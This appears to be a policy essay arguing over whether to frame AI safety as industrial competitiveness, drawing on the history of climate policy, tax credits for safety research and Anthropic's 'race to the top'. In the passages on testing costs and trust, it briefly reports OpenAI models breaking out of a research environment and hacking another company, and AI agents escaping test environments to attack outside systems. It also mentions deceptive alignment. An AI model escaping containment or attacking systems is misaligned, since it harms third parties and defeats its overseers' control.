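# Does framing AI safety as industrial competitiveness strengthen or dilute risk reduction?

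## How climate policy turned to industrial strategy, and what the same turn means for AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. A government can try to reduce that harm by restricting what AI companies do or by making safe products profitable. Some lawyers and policy writers now defend the second approach with the competitiveness frame, the argument that AI safety deserves support because it will make the country or its firms richer, stronger or more trusted than their rivals.

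Climate policy has already made a similar change in its arguments. In the 1990s, economists and diplomats mostly wanted to cap carbon dioxide emissions or put a price on them. By the early 2020s, the United States, China and the European Union were all spending public money to build clean-energy industries, and their leaders defended the spending by citing jobs, supply chains and security as well as warming. People who want AI safety to make the same change hope for the same political success. Their critics fear that safety would be diluted, with measures surviving only where they also served growth. Both positions should be judged by risk reduction, meaning a fall in the expected harm from AI, and not just by growth in safety spending or the number of safety firms.

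### The tools

Most of the vocabulary comes from environmental economics.

- An externality is a cost that an activity puts on people who are not party to it, so that the market price leaves it out. A coal plant sells cheap electricity while people downwind breathe its smoke.
- An emissions standard is a legal ceiling on what a plant, car or factory may emit. A rule might allow a power station a fixed weight of sulphur dioxide for each unit of coal it burns.
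- A carbon tax puts a price on each tonne of carbon dioxide. At $40 a tonne, a factory has reason to make every cut that costs it less than $40.
- A tradable permit is a right to emit one tonne, within a total that the government fixes (hence "cap-and-trade"). A plant that can cut cheaply sells its spare permits to one that cannot.
- Industrial policy is government action meant to build up chosen industries. A state lends a battery maker the money for its first factory.
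- Incentives, or "carrots", reward wanted behaviour. The buyer of an electric car gets a tax credit.
- Binding limits, or "sticks", forbid, cap or charge for harmful behaviour. A government bans leaded petrol.

Pollution control consists of standards, taxes and permits. Green industrial strategy is industrial policy for clean technologies, which governments justify by jobs, growth and security as well as by emissions cuts.

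Permits can cut pollution at a lower cost than uniform standards because some plants can reduce it for less than others. Suppose one plant can cut sulphur at $100 a ton and another at $500, and the government wants 20 tons less. A rule that makes each plant cut ten tons costs $6,000. If the second plant can pay the first to make all 20 tons of cuts, the same reduction costs $2,000. A carbon tax also takes advantage of differences in cost, but it fixes the price of emissions and leaves the quantity uncertain, while a cap with permits does the reverse.

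### From acid rain to the Clean Industrial Deal

Until 1990, American air-pollution regulators mainly set one emission rate for a whole class of plants or specified the equipment each plant had to install. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) describe in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* how electric utilities met the 1970s standards for local air quality by building more than 400 tall chimneys. These cleared the air nearby, but the sulphur travelled tens or hundreds of miles downwind and fell as acid rain.

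Congress responded in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 with the first large market in emissions allowances, which aimed to cut sulphur dioxide by 10 million tons a year from the 1980 level. From 1995 the law covered the 263 most polluting coal-fired generating units. From 2000 it capped total emissions at 8.95 million tons for about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fuelled plant in the continental United States. Plants received their allowances free. Monitors measured the gas continuously, and owners paid $2,000 for each ton a plant emitted beyond its allowances. Compliance was nearly 100 per cent. Power-plant emissions fell by 36 per cent between 1990 and 2004 while coal-fired generation rose by a quarter, and Schmalensee and Stavins estimated that the market cost 15 to 90 per cent less than prescriptive rules would have.

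That success shaped the first generation of climate policy. Carbon dioxide harms the whole planet, so analysts wanted global markets. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries binding emission targets and let them trade emission rights among themselves. The United States never ratified it. The European Union at first resisted American officials' proposals for emissions trading, then adopted its own Emissions Trading System in 2003. In *Making Climate Policy Work* (2020), Cullenward and Victor judged that the vision of a global carbon market lay "in tatters". By their count, places with a carbon price of about $40 a tonne or more produced less than 1 per cent of world emissions. European prices have risen a good deal since, but no global market has appeared.

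Congress failed to pass a carbon version of the 1990 law. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act, or Waxman-Markey bill, by 219 votes to 212. It would have capped carbon dioxide emissions across the economy. Opponents called it "cap-and-tax", and the Senate gave up in July 2010. In each chamber, 87 per cent of Republicans had voted for the 1990 amendments, but only 4 per cent of House Republicans voted for Waxman-Markey.

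Why the cap failed is still disputed, and PBS (2010) had already listed about ten possible causes, from the recession to the filibuster. Driscoll (2025), in *Laying Green Groundwork*, points to household costs. Consumption supplied about 55 per cent of American growth between 2009 and 2019 and is unusually carbon-intensive there, so a carbon price threatened the economy's main source of growth, and senators of both parties worried about energy bills. Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, puts more weight on the Republican Party's move to the right and on reformers who bargained with insiders and built little support outside Washington. A policy that lowers energy bills should do better if those bills were why the cap failed, but if the cause was organised partisan opposition, subsidies may meet the same opponents later, as American clean-energy credits did in 2025.

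China pursued clean energy primarily for industrial development. In 2010 Beijing listed renewable energy among its "strategic emerging industries", and the Made in China 2025 plan of 2015 extended the push to raise exports of goods it considered strategic. Mehling's *In the Vortex of Great Power Competition* (2025) lists the means: direct subsidies, cheap loans, tax breaks, public procurement, state investment funds, forced technology transfer and preferential access to raw materials. Chinese firms came to dominate nearly all the supply chains for solar panels, batteries, electric cars and the minerals that go into them. China now accounts for more than three quarters of world investment in low-carbon manufacturing. But cheap coal power kept growing alongside solar manufacturing, and in 2023 China accounted for 95 per cent of the world's new coal-fired power construction.

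The Inflation Reduction Act, which President Joe Biden signed in August 2022, was the American response to the failure of 2010 and to China's lead. It paid part of the cost of wind farms, solar plants, batteries, electric cars and the factories that make their parts, mainly through tax credits. A household buying a new electric car could claim up to $7,500, and the full sum depended on where the battery's minerals and components came from. Power projects received a bonus for using American-made equipment. According to Mehling, the act and the infrastructure law of 2021 together assigned up to $1 trillion to clean energy, low-carbon manufacturing, electric vehicles and appliances, and climate resilience. The act's only notable new penalty was a fee on methane.

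Jane Flegal, who had directed industrial emissions policy in Biden's White House, explained the strategy's purpose in an essay for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. The strategy had to make clean technology cheap, bring visible benefits to communities soon (including those that depend on fossil fuels), and strengthen a coalition that would later ask for more. She hoped for a "green spiral", in which each round of investment makes the next round of climate policy easier to pass.

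European governments saw the American credits as a threat to their factories. The EU loosened its rules on state aid, and its Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024 set a target for domestic production of clean technology. A commentary in Project Syndicate described this as a paradigm shift in European economic governance. In 2025 the European Commission introduced the Clean Industrial Deal, which gave equal weight to competitiveness and decarbonisation and came with proposals to reduce environmental reporting requirements. The EU also imposed tariffs on subsidised Chinese electric cars. The tariffs may protect European carmakers, but they also make it more expensive to switch from petrol. This conflict within green industrial strategy does not arise with a plain carbon tax.

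By 2026 security, as well as jobs, had become a reason to decarbonise. The industrial strategist Göran Roos told ISDP (2026), a Stockholm institute, that European climate, industrial and trade policy were no longer separable from defence procurement. His examples included joint purchasing and stockpiling of raw materials, and a new import regime that cut quotas by about 47 per cent. Two months into that year's US-Israeli war on Iran, 59 countries met in Colombia to discuss moving away from fossil fuels. Phenomenal World's *Against Carbon Shock Therapy* (2026) reports that a German official promised them the change would leave countries "more resilient".

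The EU and China combine industrial policy with carbon markets. The EU kept its market, raised its targets and added industrial policy, while China built its green industries first and later opened an emissions trading system that is now the largest in the world. Only the United States used federal subsidies in place of a cap, which Congress had refused to pass. All three share a justification for industrial policy. The political scientist Meckling (2025) found that policymakers name strategic competitiveness and climate mitigation more often than any other goals for green industrial policy, and that China, the EU and the United States had produced 60 per cent of all such measures by 2023.

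### Why subsidies pass where limits fail

Julius Andersson and Jared Finnegan (2025) explain the political difference in *Complementary but Different*, a brief for the FREE Network, a group of economic research institutes. They write that a carbon tax imposes costs that are immediate, local and easy to see, in return for benefits that arrive later and spread over the whole world. With a subsidy, the benefits are local and visible, such as a new factory and its jobs, while the cost is hard to notice within general taxation or public debt.

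Opponents of a carbon cap are also better organised than its supporters. A coal company knows what a cap would cost it and already employs lobbyists. The people who would gain are mostly scattered or too young to vote, and some of the firms that would gain do not exist yet. Industrial policy creates those firms. *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (2015), by Jonas Meckling and three colleagues, argues that green industrial policy builds support for carbon regulation. Grist's *Want a global carbon price?* identifies the new supporters as low-carbon industries and their investors, who stand to gain and are well organised. Subsidies may also split the opposition. According to *The Decarbonization Bargain*, a growing number of carbon-intensive industries that are able to clean up have left the fossil-fuel camp and joined green groups in demanding public money.

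Rivalry between countries also favours subsidies over carbon taxes. The first country to tax carbon raises its own energy costs and may lose factories to its neighbours, while the first to subsidise clean technology attracts factories and puts pressure on its neighbours to copy it. Andersson and Finnegan treat the outcome as an equilibrium, meaning that once all the large economies subsidise, none gains by stopping alone. A treaty on carbon taxes is not an equilibrium unless its signatories can punish one another, because each gains by quietly cutting its own tax. The EU's reaction to the Inflation Reduction Act fits this pattern. The AI Now Institute's *To Innovate or to Regulate?* also lists the perceived need to "keep up" with other countries' green subsidies among the reasons for Europe's return to industrial policy.

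Flegal argued that subsidies can make stricter regulation easier to justify, in response to critics who said the American strategy offered incentives but no penalties. Regulators in the United States must weigh the cost of complying with a new rule. If a subsidy has already made carbon capture affordable, the agency can justify a stricter limit on power stations than it could have before. Driscoll adds that most countries with a carbon price had adopted green industrial policies first. This suggests that industrial policy helps lead to carbon pricing but doesn't prove it, because a country with strong green parties might well adopt both and start with the easier one.

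The coalition argument has a gap that matters for AI. Firms that receive a subsidy want it to continue, but they want a limit only if it hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. A solar company meets that condition because a carbon price makes coal more expensive, but an oil company with a tax credit for capturing carbon may not. *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) supports the general strategy but warns of "excess rent capture", where firms receive more public money than the job requires, and of lock-in, where early choices of technology become hard to undo.

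In Sweden, support for industry has grown while a constraint on emissions has weakened. The country was long a world leader in carbon pricing, but its government has since cut tax rates on transport fuel, and transport emissions have risen. The government has also proposed up to $40 billion in state loans and loan guarantees to help finance ten new nuclear reactors. Sweden expects the reactors by 2045, so they will not prevent the emissions from fuel burned now. The OECD's *Climate policies and Sweden's green industrial revolution* describes new industry gathering pace in the north, powered by abundant clean electricity, and warns in the same passage that policy changes are moving the national 2030 target out of reach.

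Andersson and Finnegan object that Sweden is treating the tools as substitutes when they affect different costs. A carbon price raises the running costs of fossil energy, which are mostly fuel, while cheap public credit lowers the building costs of wind, solar and nuclear power, which are mostly capital. Subsidies also require a government that can fund them and some luck in choosing firms. The battery maker Northvolt, founded in 2015 as Europe's challenger to Chinese producers, went bankrupt after production delays and mounting losses. The Swedish state had given it some help but would not match Chinese levels of support. The reactor loans may not have caused the fuel-tax cuts, which a government worried about petrol prices might have made anyway. But the case shows that a country can spend more on green industry without tightening its limits.

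### Four ways to sell AI safety as an advantage

In *The AI Revolution Mirrors the Green Transition* (2026), climate economists Bauer and Wagner compare the two fields' huge upfront investment, threatened jobs and rivalry between Washington and Beijing. However, they write about building data centres and power plants. Applying the climate lesson to AI safety assumes that a country can sell safety itself or gain a competitive advantage from it.

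*Racing to Safety* (2026), by the American law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, states that belief most fully. It argues that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe, because the companies keep the rewards of power while the public carries the gravest risks. Ordinary regulation would make companies bear those risks, but American policymakers see AI as a race with China and regulation as a handicap for the United States. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel therefore propose tax credits for safety research, and promise that safety will become "America's decisive advantage". The same reasoning led climate policy from the failed cap of 2010 to the tax credits of 2022, but the AI argument has involved China from the start.

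"Advantage" can mean at least four things here, and each relies on a different party having a reason to care.

Safety can be part of a product's quality, as Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* using the example of Volvo. In 1956 Ford sold seat belts for a $9 surcharge and gained no competitive advantage. In 1959 Volvo made the three-point belt standard and let competitors use the design, and it went on to build one of the best-known car brands. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a similar incentive for AI. Businesses that build on a model bear costs when it behaves unsafely, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the provider invests in safety to charge that higher fee. Competition among those businesses generally raises the investment. But this incentive depends on buyers bearing the costs of unsafe models. A seat belt protects the person who bought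 the car, whereas many of the worst harms from AI would fall on people who aren't customers.

A second version treats safety as something a country can export. Foreign customers might pay for AI assurance, which means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems. According to Spokes Wiki's *Israel AI Strategy 2026*, Israel's draft AI strategy proposes a "global validation hub for AI applications" and a larger Israeli presence in the bodies that write international standards. Arbel's related idea is to export standards instead of services. Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency credits, and he expects foreign AI developers to do the same if American buyers get a tax credit for certified systems.

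Another competitiveness argument is that safety builds trust, which speeds adoption. Hospitals, banks and ministries hold back from technology they think is unreliable, so a country whose AI is trusted will put it to use sooner. This trust differs from product quality because the whole sector shares it, and one company's accident can frighten off everyone's customers. But faster adoption can increase total harm even when each use becomes safer. If safety work cuts the expected harm from each use by 30 per cent, and the resulting trust doubles the number of uses, total expected harm rises by 40 per cent. Climate policy faces the same problem when emission intensity, the carbon emitted per unit of output, falls while total emissions rise.

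The last version presents safety as a way to protect national power. The customer is the state, which wants models that its enemies cannot steal, sabotage or turn against it. Lorber (2026) observes in *The Battle over Access to Artificial Intelligence* that governments increasingly treat access to the most advanced models as a strategic asset, subject to export controls and foreign policy. This version is also the most easily turned against safety. Vice President J. D. Vance told the 2025 Paris AI summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in ORF Middle East's *AI Safety on the Chopping Block*).

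### Words, instruments and results

An official who adopts one of these arguments changes the language of the debate, but the government might not choose a different policy instrument as a result, and a different instrument might not reduce the risk.

Skocpol reports that during and after the fight over the Waxman-Markey bill, consultants urged American environmentalists to talk about "green jobs", public health and dependence on foreign oil, and to avoid mentioning global warming. The campaign changed its language, but the policy it promoted was still a cap on carbon, which failed.

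Framing AI in terms of national power and competitiveness can lead to restrictions as well as subsidies. In June 2026 the Trump administration, which had spent its first year removing rules on AI, placed sweeping restrictions on the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to i24NEWS's *Military use, cyberattacks and political messaging*, the administration feared that China, Russia or criminal hackers would use the models to launch cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

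Industrial policy can also fail to produce the intended result. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which each developer divides its spending between safety, which sets the probability of a disaster, and performance, which sets how well it competes. In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the probability of disaster arbitrarily small. Subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals typically helps more than subsidising the rivals, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes the world less safe. These results are theoretical and depend on how the model represents the race, but they show that giving money to the more careful company does not necessarily reduce risk, because it can spend the subsidy on performance too, and its rivals can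 respond.

Even the sulphur market, as clean an experiment as environmental policy has offered, produced results that its designers had not planned. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early emission cuts to the earlier deregulation of railways, which made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana cheap to ship east. Congress had wanted to save forests and lakes from acid rain, but more than 95 per cent of the benefits were to human health, from fewer fine particles in the air. Analysts could work this out because they could count the tons of sulphur emitted.

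### Why there is no tonne of AI risk

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from. Statisticians can estimate a country's yearly emissions from energy use by multiplying the fuel it burned by the fuel's carbon content, and can add up the results across countries. Tonnes emitted are still only a proxy for harm, since a tonne of sulphur does more damage when released upwind of a city than over the sea, but an instrument in a chimney can measure them.

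Expected harm from AI is a different kind of sum, which adds up the probability of each possible harm multiplied by the damage it would do. People can measure some of these harms, such as money lost to fraud, but not the largest ones. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 20 a year and another at 1 in 1,000. A year without catastrophe is 95 per cent likely on the first view and 99.9 per cent likely on the second, so one such year barely helps to show which expert is right. The probabilities also depend on who uses a model and how good everyone else's defences are, and a tally of the models themselves would miss both.

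The available substitutes are also flawed. Arbel, who wants governments to reward safety, concedes that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, so a company can present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety. Research budgets, passed audits and new assurance firms are easy to count, but each could increase while risk increased too.

This limits the choice of penalties as much as the choice of rewards, because taxes and permit markets both need a quantity to charge for or trade. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a permit scheme for AI, but the scheme is meant to improve efficiency, so as to widen access and reduce environmental harm, with safety benefits as a side effect. A government that wants to make AI companies reduce the risk of catastrophic harm has to use older tools, namely rules about conduct and liability for damage. The 400 chimneys show how rules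 about conduct can go wrong.

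## The case that national advantage gives firms and governments a reason to make AI safe

When criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, and the model's developer keeps its profit. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel start from this externality. Competition may add to the problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, an economic model that UChicago Harris (the University of Chicago's public policy school) publicised in 2026, describes companies that are racing to build human-level AI and cannot spend on safety what they spend on speed.

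Economists would usually make the company pay for the harm, through liability, a tax or a rule. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel think the rivalry with China has largely ruled this out in the United States. In August 2026 David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, said a federal regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China". He called it "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that restaurants and carmakers thrive under regulation, and that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's. Restaurants are a weak example because American ones don't compete with Chinese ones, but carmakers do have foreign rivals.

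Eyal-Cohen and Arbel look for measures that a legislator who agrees with Sacks could still vote for, instead of trying to win this argument. In their scheme, the government would pay for safety for the sake of national advantage, and companies would produce it because they were paid to.

### Three uses of the tax code

Under the research credit, a company would subtract part of its spending on safety research from its tax bill. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed a 2025 draft of the article, lists the work that would qualify, including alignment research (getting a system to behave as its makers intend), testing against deliberate attacks, interpretability (working out why a model produces a given answer), and training staff in secure design.

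The precedent is the American tax credit for "orphan drugs", medicines for diseases too rare to repay the cost of developing them. Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983, and regulators have since approved hundreds of these drugs. Arbel points out that pharmaceutical companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit changed which projects they chose. He sees the same allocation problem at OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured and, by his account, gave it 1 or 2 per cent. But the 1983 act also gave companies seven years of exclusive rights to market an approved drug, and a drug had to satisfy the regulator before it could earn anything, whereas AI safety research has no equivalent test.

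As a consumer incentive, Arbel suggests a tax credit of perhaps 10 per cent on what a business pays for a certified model. If a certified model costs $100 and an uncertified one $95, the credit lowers the certified model's price to $90, and its developer can recover the cost of certification through extra sales. Certifiers would look for properties that buyers tend to overlook, such as safeguards against misuse and resistance to "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its makers' aims. Nobody yet has a full set of criteria, so Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year.

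Under recapture, if a developer has claimed tax benefits and its system then causes a serious safety failure, the tax authority takes the benefits back and the government spends the money on public safety research. Recapture by itself is a weak deterrent because a developer can't lose more than it claimed, and it doesn't penalize developers that claimed nothing.

The 2025 draft filled this gap with tax surcharges on developers whose systems created preventable dangers. Its abstract, reprinted by TaxProf Blog (2025), listed "escalating tax penalties for non-compliance" as a separate mechanism and did not mention China. The abstract of the 2026 version opens with the race the White House wants to win and lists recapture but no separate penalties. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel may have just shortened the list. Still, the revised abstract uses more competitive language and omits the clearest binding limit,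 as critics of the competitiveness frame would expect. Surcharges would also revive Sacks's objection. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists weaker competitiveness and relocation to lower-tax countries among the reasons against AI taxes, along with the danger that firms will treat the tax as a fee and carry on as before.

### What a credit would change

The invented figures below, in millions of dollars, show how a 30 per cent credit for safety research would affect three projects that each cost $10 million.

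| Project | Developer earns | Expected harm to others | Profit without credit | Profit with credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety project | 8 | falls by 40 | −2 | +1 |
| Capability project | 25 | rises by 60 | +15 | +15 |
| Catastrophe research | 2 | falls by 400 | −8 | −5 |

The safety project is worth doing because it costs $10 million and produces $48 million of benefits. The developer receives only $8 million of those benefits, so without help it would lose $2 million and turn the project down. The $3 million credit turns that loss into a $1 million gain, and the public avoids $40 million of expected harm.

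The capability project earns the developer $15 million with or without the credit. This makes the scheme politically attractive because, as Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write, tax incentives "can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable". But it also means that the credit does not reduce the risk from the capability project. If the developer carries out both of the first two projects, expected harm to others still rises by $20 million. A tax equal to the harm would have stopped the capability project.

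The catastrophe research would do the most good, but the credit is too small to make it happen. A 30 per cent credit can only make a project worthwhile for a company if the project already returns at least 70 cents on the dollar, so it favours safety work that is nearly commercial. Work that prevents rare disasters earns its developer very little, and would need a much larger credit or a public grant. According to Narotzki, the 2025 draft did include direct research subsidies.

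The example also assumes that the developer has enough engineers and chips to pursue every profitable project. Yet Arbel expects the credit to influence a research director deciding where to send the next team of engineers or the next cluster of chips. A single team will go to the capability project, which earns $15 million against $1 million, and the credit would have to exceed 170 per cent to reverse that choice. Arbel's argument works better for a company that has already staffed its best capability projects, because the next one may earn so little that a modest credit changes the decision.

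*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a 25 per cent tax credit that would expire after ten years. To claim it, a company would have to spend more on qualifying research than it had the year before, publish its findings and maintain a public policy for managing the risks of its models. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group was trying to get the credit into that year's budget package, which Congress passed in July without it.

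The value of such a credit depends on its design. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel illustrates the group's proposal with a fictional developer that earns $1 billion and spends $40 million on qualifying research. He exempts income equal to 25 per cent of that spending, or $10 million, from tax. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, the exemption is worth $2.1 million, or about 5 per cent of the research spending. A true credit would be worth $10 million. A subsidy of 5 per cent would leave the safety project in the table unprofitable.

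A company that loses money has no tax bill to reduce, so Haykel suggests the government could pay it the credit in cash or let it sell the credit. This would have mattered for Anthropic, a leading AI company and one of the most vocal about safety. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reported that it was on course to spend $2.8 billion more cash in 2025 than it took in.

### Relabelling

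Much of the research that makes a model safer also makes it easier to sell. A model that follows instructions reliably is less likely to do something dangerous and is a better product. One of the eight qualifying areas in the Americans for Responsible Innovation memo is "human-AI collaboration", which could cover much ordinary product design. A company could therefore claim the credit for work it was going to do anyway.

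Arbel thinks the most serious objection to subsidizing safety research is that it is hard to tell apart from capability research. He replies that AI companies already have all the incentive they need to invest in capability, so it would be "economically irrational" for them to invent elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy to it, especially when discovery would damage their reputations.

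This is a fair answer to the fear that companies will divert the money, but they could simply relabel work they already do. Suppose a developer spends $200 million a year making its products more reliable. If it can describe this as safety research, a 30 per cent credit brings in $60 million for the cost of the paperwork. The research doesn't change, but the official figures show a large rise in safety spending.

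Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's better reply is auditing. According to the summary of the 2025 draft on Arbel's website, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would draw on its experience with ordinary research credits, demand detailed safety documents and use benchmarks as the industry develops them. That experience is only partly reassuring. Roberson, Donatello and colleagues write in *Research Credit Audits* that the IRS has intensified its scrutiny of research-credit claims in recent years. Examiners already have to decide what counts as research. For a safety credit, they would also have to decide what the research was for, in a field where developers are often unsure how dangerous a model is. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that it could not always tell whether its models had passed the danger thresholds it had set.

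The requirement that spending rise every year gives some protection, but less than it seems. In Haykel's example the 25 per cent applies to all qualifying research, so a developer that raised its spending from $39 million to $40 million could claim on the full $40 million. With a true credit, the public would pay $10 million for $1 million of additional work, whereas a credit on the increase alone would cost $250,000. Publication is probably the stronger safeguard, because it would let outside researchers see what the public had paid for.

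Narotzki also reports the reply that waiting for perfect measurements would favour capability in the meantime. The draft proposed starting with broad categories of spending that auditors can verify, and refining them as the field matures. That seems reasonable if the early credits are small, but it would be a poor basis for a large permanent subsidy, since the companies that benefited most from the broad early categories would have a strong incentive to defend them.

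### Trust and adoption

Safety could also give a country an advantage without subsidy, by making people more willing to use AI. Wilson (2024) argues in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* that a country gains nothing from inventing AI if its businesses won't use it. At the time, 5 per cent of American businesses used AI and 39 per cent of Americans said they would trust it at work. People board aeroplanes and buy packaged food because they expect someone to have tested these products, and Wilson expected testing to build similar trust in AI.

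Wilson also argued that the tests were too cheap to slow anyone down. She estimated that a good set of pre-release tests would cost about $235,000, or 0.12 per cent of the estimated $191 million that Google spent training its Gemini model. *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024), a report from the Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group where she worked, estimated that testing would cost less than 0.5 per cent as much as training. It added that mandatory tests before public release would not hold back the armed forces, which could arrange to use models earlier.

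These figures cover only the cost of running the tests. A company that fails one may have to delay its product, which is likely to cost far more. Kahn reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion, or $1.25 billion a week. If a week's delay to a new model cost the company just 1 per cent of a week's revenue, it would lose $12.5 million, more than 50 times Wilson's estimate for the tests. Delays can last weeks. After OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment in July 2026 and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest training runs on hold for longer.

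The adoption argument has also become weaker in one respect, because businesses evidently didn't need mandatory testing before they would buy AI. Anthropic's revenue in August was running at more than seven times its rate at the end of 2025, although Congress had still not required any company to test its models before release. Some businesses do care about safety, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn in 2025 that "businesses value trust and reliability". But Kahn concluded that the company was winning customers largely because its models performed better at tasks such as coding.

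Distrust may do more damage through politics than through lost sales. Americans' poor opinion of AI has contributed to opposition to new data centres. Amodei calls the problem "a crisis of trust" that no marketing campaign can fix, and he thinks companies must deliver the benefits they promised, such as cures for diseases. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, instead calls for enforceable standards and independent oversight. He was writing in September 2026, after several AI agents had escaped their test environments that summer and attacked outside systems.

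Wilson had also proposed binding limits, under which Congress would allow the most powerful models onto the market only if they passed their tests or their developers had dealt with the risks. This use of the competitiveness frame would directly restrict dangerous products and would probably reduce risk more than a tax credit, but it faces the political opposition that led Eyal-Cohen and Arbel to turn to the tax code.

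### The race to the top

Anthropic's version of the argument relies on companies copying one another. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a given level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic hoped that its rivals would feel pressure to publish similar policies, and that these would then become industry standards or the basis for laws. It calls this a "race to the top", in which companies compete to strengthen their safeguards rather than weaken them.

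Anthropic says this partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and some companies introduced comparable filters against requests for help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic was not the only influence, since the British government was also asking AI companies for their safety policies in the autumn of 2023, before its summit at Bletchley Park. But the theory predicts that other companies will copy a voluntary policy and that laws will follow, and this happened without a subsidy. However, the laws Anthropic describes require developers to publish a plan, and a developer can comply without accepting any fixed limit on how dangerous its models may be.

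The race may work less well for demanding measures. Anthropic found that it could implement its middle tier of safeguards alone, but it doubts that any single company could meet the highest. It cites a RAND report which concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes part of its reasoning, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Effective Altruism Forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.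 Rivals will copy safeguards that are easy to adopt, but they may not join a company in a long pause, because they would lose their position.

Competition between countries might raise safety standards in a similar way. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that it is increasingly difficult for China's AI industry to treat safety as a secondary concern. If Chinese developers begin to compete on safety, it will be harder to argue that safety work gives China an advantage.

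### Rewards where legislation is blocked

Arbel calls tax credits and several other rewards "catalytic regulation". Tax credits need an act of Congress, but a government can offer some of the other rewards when legislators won't pass a safety law. Under his proposed AI Safety Charter, developers with good safety records would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. He would also create a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year, and a public leaderboard showing who had solved recognised safety problems first.

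Arbel's evidence that prestige can change behaviour comes from other industries. The Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which the United States created in 1987, carries no cash prize, yet a study for the government estimated that its benefits were about 820 times its costs. Workplaces in a voluntary federal safety programme have injury rates about 50 per cent below their industry averages, but the programme only admits workplaces that already have good injury records, so it may not have caused all of that difference. Arbel also cites the nuclear industry, which set up its own safety body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. However, nuclear plants already had a federal regulator with the power to shut them down, and American AI developers have no equivalent.

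Arbel recognises that competition on safety gives a company a reason to keep a new safety technique secret, although the public would be better off if every developer used it. Volvo shared its seat belt, but a company whose sales depended on being safer than its rivals might not do the same. Arbel proposes letting the company patent the technique but requiring the company to license it to competitors at a modest royalty. This would preserve some of the reward while letting the technique spread.

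He does not present rewards as a permanent substitute for rules. Safety research the government funds now could produce the tests a later law would need, and courts could treat the best companies' practices as the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases. In another article for AI Frontiers, *Instead of Nationalizing AI, Give the Government a Pause Button*, he supports giving the government the power to halt AI development. Winter and Bullock (2026) similarly recommend in *Radical Optionality* that governments avoid overregulating in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate competently later.

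Arbel argues that the country would be better off with these incentives than without them, because they are cheap and "foreclose nothing". Legally he is right, because Congress can pass a safety credit one year and a limit the next. But a legislator could cite the credit as proof that the government had already dealt with AI safety, and vote against the limit for that reason.

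## The case that safety ends up serving growth

Critics of the competitiveness frame expect legislators to use safety incentives this way, and they think the problem goes well beyond tax credits. Much of their case comes from the AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)*, a 2024 essay collection on how governments promote their AI industries. The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, found that a growing, well-funded campaign was presenting public spending on AI as support for innovation and rules on AI as a threat to national competitiveness.

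In the AI Now Institute's essay on the United States, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West argue that the comparison with climate policy fails because climate change gave green subsidies a broad coalition of supporters and a clear objective, while American policymakers simply assumed that more AI was progress. Kak and West ask, "progress toward what?" Their example is the National AI Research Resource, a $2.6 billion plan to give academics the computing power that only large companies can afford. Its designers justified it as a way to widen access, but the members of Congress who introduced a bill to create it warned instead, in their fact sheet, that Britain and China were building public supercomputers.

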